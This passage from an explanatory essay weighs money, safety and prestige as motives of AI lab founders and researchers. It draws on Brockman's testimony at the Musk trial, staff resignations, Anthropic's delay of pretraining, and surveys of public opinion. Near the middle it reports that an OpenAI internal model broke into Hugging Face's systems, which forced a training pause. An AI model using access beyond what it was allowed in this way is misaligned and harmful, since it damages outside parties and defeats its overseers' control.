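The emails also contain a little evidence about investors. In January 2018 Brockman reported some interest in donating to OpenAI but a "very large appetite" for investing in it. Two months later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, wrote that four or five large corporations seemed willing to cap their returns at 50 times their investment just to get access. Early access to the technology may have mattered to these companies as much as profit. Zilis was passing on what Altman had told her, and her email does not name the corporations.

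### Brockman's $30 billion

At the trial in May 2026, Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him about a 2017 entry in his private journal that read, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

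Brockman testified that he was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or start a company without him. He said that if he could reach a billion dollars either way, he would not care which option they chose, according to the Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. Musk's lawyer, Molo, then asked several times why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. The judge said Brockman "hasn't really answered the question." The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that Brockman had also planned to donate $100,000 to the nonprofit but never did.

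Brockman told the court that compensation was "certainly secondary to the mission." He received his equity in 2018, when OpenAI's commercial success was uncertain, according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). He could not have known that the shares would be worth so much, so the size of his fortune is weak evidence of what he wanted at the time. The journal entry is better evidence. It shows that he hoped to become very rich, but not that he would have left if he had expected to earn less.

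Altman says he owns no equity in OpenAI, which counts against money as his main motive but not against influence or fame. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), which settled his legal claims but left the founders' motives an open question.

### Refusals and resignations

Researchers reveal more about their priorities when they give up pay than when they describe their motives. OpenAI's founding researchers joined in 2015 even though DeepMind was reportedly preparing large counteroffers. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI first offered its founding team salaries of $175,000.

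OpenAI's early staff gave up less than it seems. The day after its launch, OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. Staff could also receive shares in startups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm Altman then ran. Brockman calculated that a $125,000 bonus taken in these shares might eventually be worth about $750,000. In 2018 Cade Metz reported in The New York Times, using tax filings, that OpenAI had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016.

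Brockman's notes from early 2016 show how two other researchers responded to lower pay. Ian Goodfellow, who was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google, said money was not his main concern. He joined OpenAI but was back at Google by January 2018. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. He did not join until 2023. In 2025, however, he initially refused Meta's reported offer of up to $1.5 billion, far more than the pay he had hesitated to give up.

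Some people have left labs over safety. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." He then joined Anthropic. His move is evidence that he objected to how OpenAI was behaving, but not that he objected to building frontier AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He believed this would cost him equity that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' equity. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the group wants the United States and China to agree on a temporary pause in frontier research.

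These cases show that some people put safety or independence ahead of money, but not how common such people are, because someone who quietly accepts a good offer rarely makes the news.

### Anthropic delays a model

A company's claim to put safety first can also be tested by what it gives up. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests while rivals were launching their own models and he was closing a large funding round. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the tests took almost a week, a delay Amodei called "painful", and showed that the model was less dangerous than feared.

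On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people intend. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

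The company also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would arrive.

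| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

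In the model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of the 42 days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The AI Futures Project favors a pause and may tend to find smaller measures inadequate, but it calls Amodei's announcement a step in the right direction.

Even if the six-week delay had little effect on the world's safety, it could have cost Anthropic a lot of sales, because the company earns most of its revenue from its newest models. But researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, which may make the new model better when it arrives.

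Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since the company is the only source for both the original and new dates. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it would delay pretraining by more than a month. That disclosure makes the November announcement less newsworthy but the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was just a natural break between training runs. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as publicity.

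Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to its value. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. But investors clearly did not treat the six-week delay as a serious loss. Anthropic probably gave up more earlier in 2026, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei said the company had likely lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

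### Employees who want the option to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down immediately. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the number of signatures later passed 1,300.

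Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared the expected acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he thinks people will survive only if the competitors agree to slow down together. People like Gao keep working on a technology they think could be catastrophic. One explanation, given in the letter, is that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, as in the race models described earlier.

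Employees risked little by signing the letter, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Their signatures are therefore good evidence that many of them are worried, but weak evidence that they would give up pay or a promotion to reduce the danger. OpenAI did pause training that summer, after one of its internal models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced the pause, so it is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a voluntary pause would have been.

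### What the public thinks

Frontier labs have far less prestige among the general public than among investors. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

An earlier Pew survey compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 American AI experts, mostly people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public, but 55% of them had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly, close to the public's 59%. The share was 60% among experts at universities and 39% among those at private companies. People who trust companies may be more likely to work for them, or employees may come to trust companies after joining.

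Researchers can admire a lab's science without trusting its management. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, Baobao Zhang and colleagues found moderate trust in most Western technology companies and low trust in Facebook, now Meta. Meta has had to make some of the largest pay offers and still loses many of its researchers. Some researchers may want extra pay to work for a company they distrust, but Meta has also been behind its rivals technically, which could have the same effect.

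Public opinion of AI seems to have worsened in 2026. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that public anger about data centers and AI companies merged that summer with fear of AI escaping control. She says many people on the political left had distrusted AI safety advocates as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies, but some now share the advocates' cause. This is one observer's account, but voters soon gave more concrete evidence of the anger about data centers.

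On November 3, 2026, American voters opposed data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. According to Capital B, the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents mentioned electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution. People were voting on data centers near their homes, not on AGI, and could oppose one while using ChatGPT every day. Places where residents were already angry were also more likely to hold a vote.

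Public disapproval has not stopped the labs from hiring or raising money. Researchers mostly care about the opinions of other researchers, and investors about profits. But voters can make compute scarcer and more expensive by blocking data center construction, so public hostility may hurt the labs' access to compute more than their recruiting.

### Attempts to change what researchers admire

Some people who worry about AI have tried to make safety research more prestigious. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, an online forum post, proposes paying the world's 1,000 most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on the alignment problem. Anyone who found a solution that specialists could not refute would get another $100 million. The post predicts that nearly all of them would fail, but argues that this would help because they would then find it harder to dismiss the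 problem, and their colleagues would listen to them.

Excluding the prize, the plan would cost $1 billion. Readers replied that participants might believe they had solved the problem and then argue endlessly with the judges. They also said that employers would resent losing their best staff for three months, and that telling more people how powerful AGI could be might encourage them to build it. One reader suggested starting with the 50 most influential researchers instead. The offer would be less tempting today. A million dollars for three months is still more than the average pay at OpenAI, but less than Meta has offered top researchers.

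Even a modest shift in esteem toward safety research could matter, because the field is much smaller than capabilities research. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 500 on safety. If 100 capabilities researchers switched to safety, capabilities research would lose 1% of its people and safety research would grow by 20%. Most of the benefit would come from the extra safety research rather than from slower progress in capabilities.

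In a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, Katja Grace and colleagues found that 70% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. Jacob Tsimerman's move to OpenAI's safety division suggests that such work can now attract very prestigious people. But a lab's safety research may also raise the lab's standing, and so help it recruit for capabilities research.

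Other critics want to make working at a frontier lab less respectable. Jobs at oil companies can pay well without being admired. If people came to see jobs at AI labs the same way, the labs might have to pay more to attract people who care what others think. They could easily afford to, and the people who minded criticism least would be the most willing to join. A campaign against the labs could therefore leave them with fewer cautious employees unless it reduced hiring overall.

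Independent safety groups depend partly on the labs they examine for their standing. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying the evidence could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can hold Anthropic to account while it relies on the company for access.

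### Should a worried researcher join a lab?

Arguments for joining usually start from the belief that somebody will build AGI anyway. Dubach explains in *Two Anthropics* that if careful labs do not compete at the frontier, labs that care less about safety will set it. A leading lab can also publish good practices and hire the best safety researchers. Anthropic makes a similar argument about countries and wants democracies to have a commanding lead over China by 2028.

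One of StanislavKrym's readers gives illustrative numbers. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of going well if the careful lab builds it first, but only 60% if another lab does. If the careful lab competes and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a good outcome is

(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 66.7%

Without the careful lab, it is 60%.

This calculation assumes the careful lab does not change how the others behave. thezvi argues that Anthropic's race toward superintelligence pushes other companies to race too. If the extra competition lowered both the 80% and the 60% by ten points, the overall chance would fall to 56.7%, and the world would be safer without the careful lab. In this example, competing helps only if it lowers those chances by less than 6.7 points. Nobody has measured this effect. The lab's 20-point advantage is also a guess, and every lab has a reason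 to think of itself as the careful one.

A researcher may reason that if they turn down a job, the lab will hire someone less concerned about safety. That is plausible for many jobs, but not for the few people labs try hardest to recruit, because a researcher worth $100 million to a lab is unlikely to be easy to replace. Someone who is easy to replace would do little harm by joining a capabilities team, but would probably also have little influence over the lab.

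Safety researchers have a stronger case for working inside a lab. They can study the most capable models before outsiders see them, and they can read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. But they may not be free to publish what they find, and owning equity gives them a financial reason to want the lab to grow quickly. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from asking who would control AGI. They still raised the problem, so money does not always silence people, but others may never notice its influence.

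Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, has joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he said, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very many people or overthrow the government. Critics can object that he gives OpenAI credibility it has not earned. His defenders can answer that few people this worried have a vote on what a frontier lab does, and that if he resigned, his seat would probably go to someone less worried.
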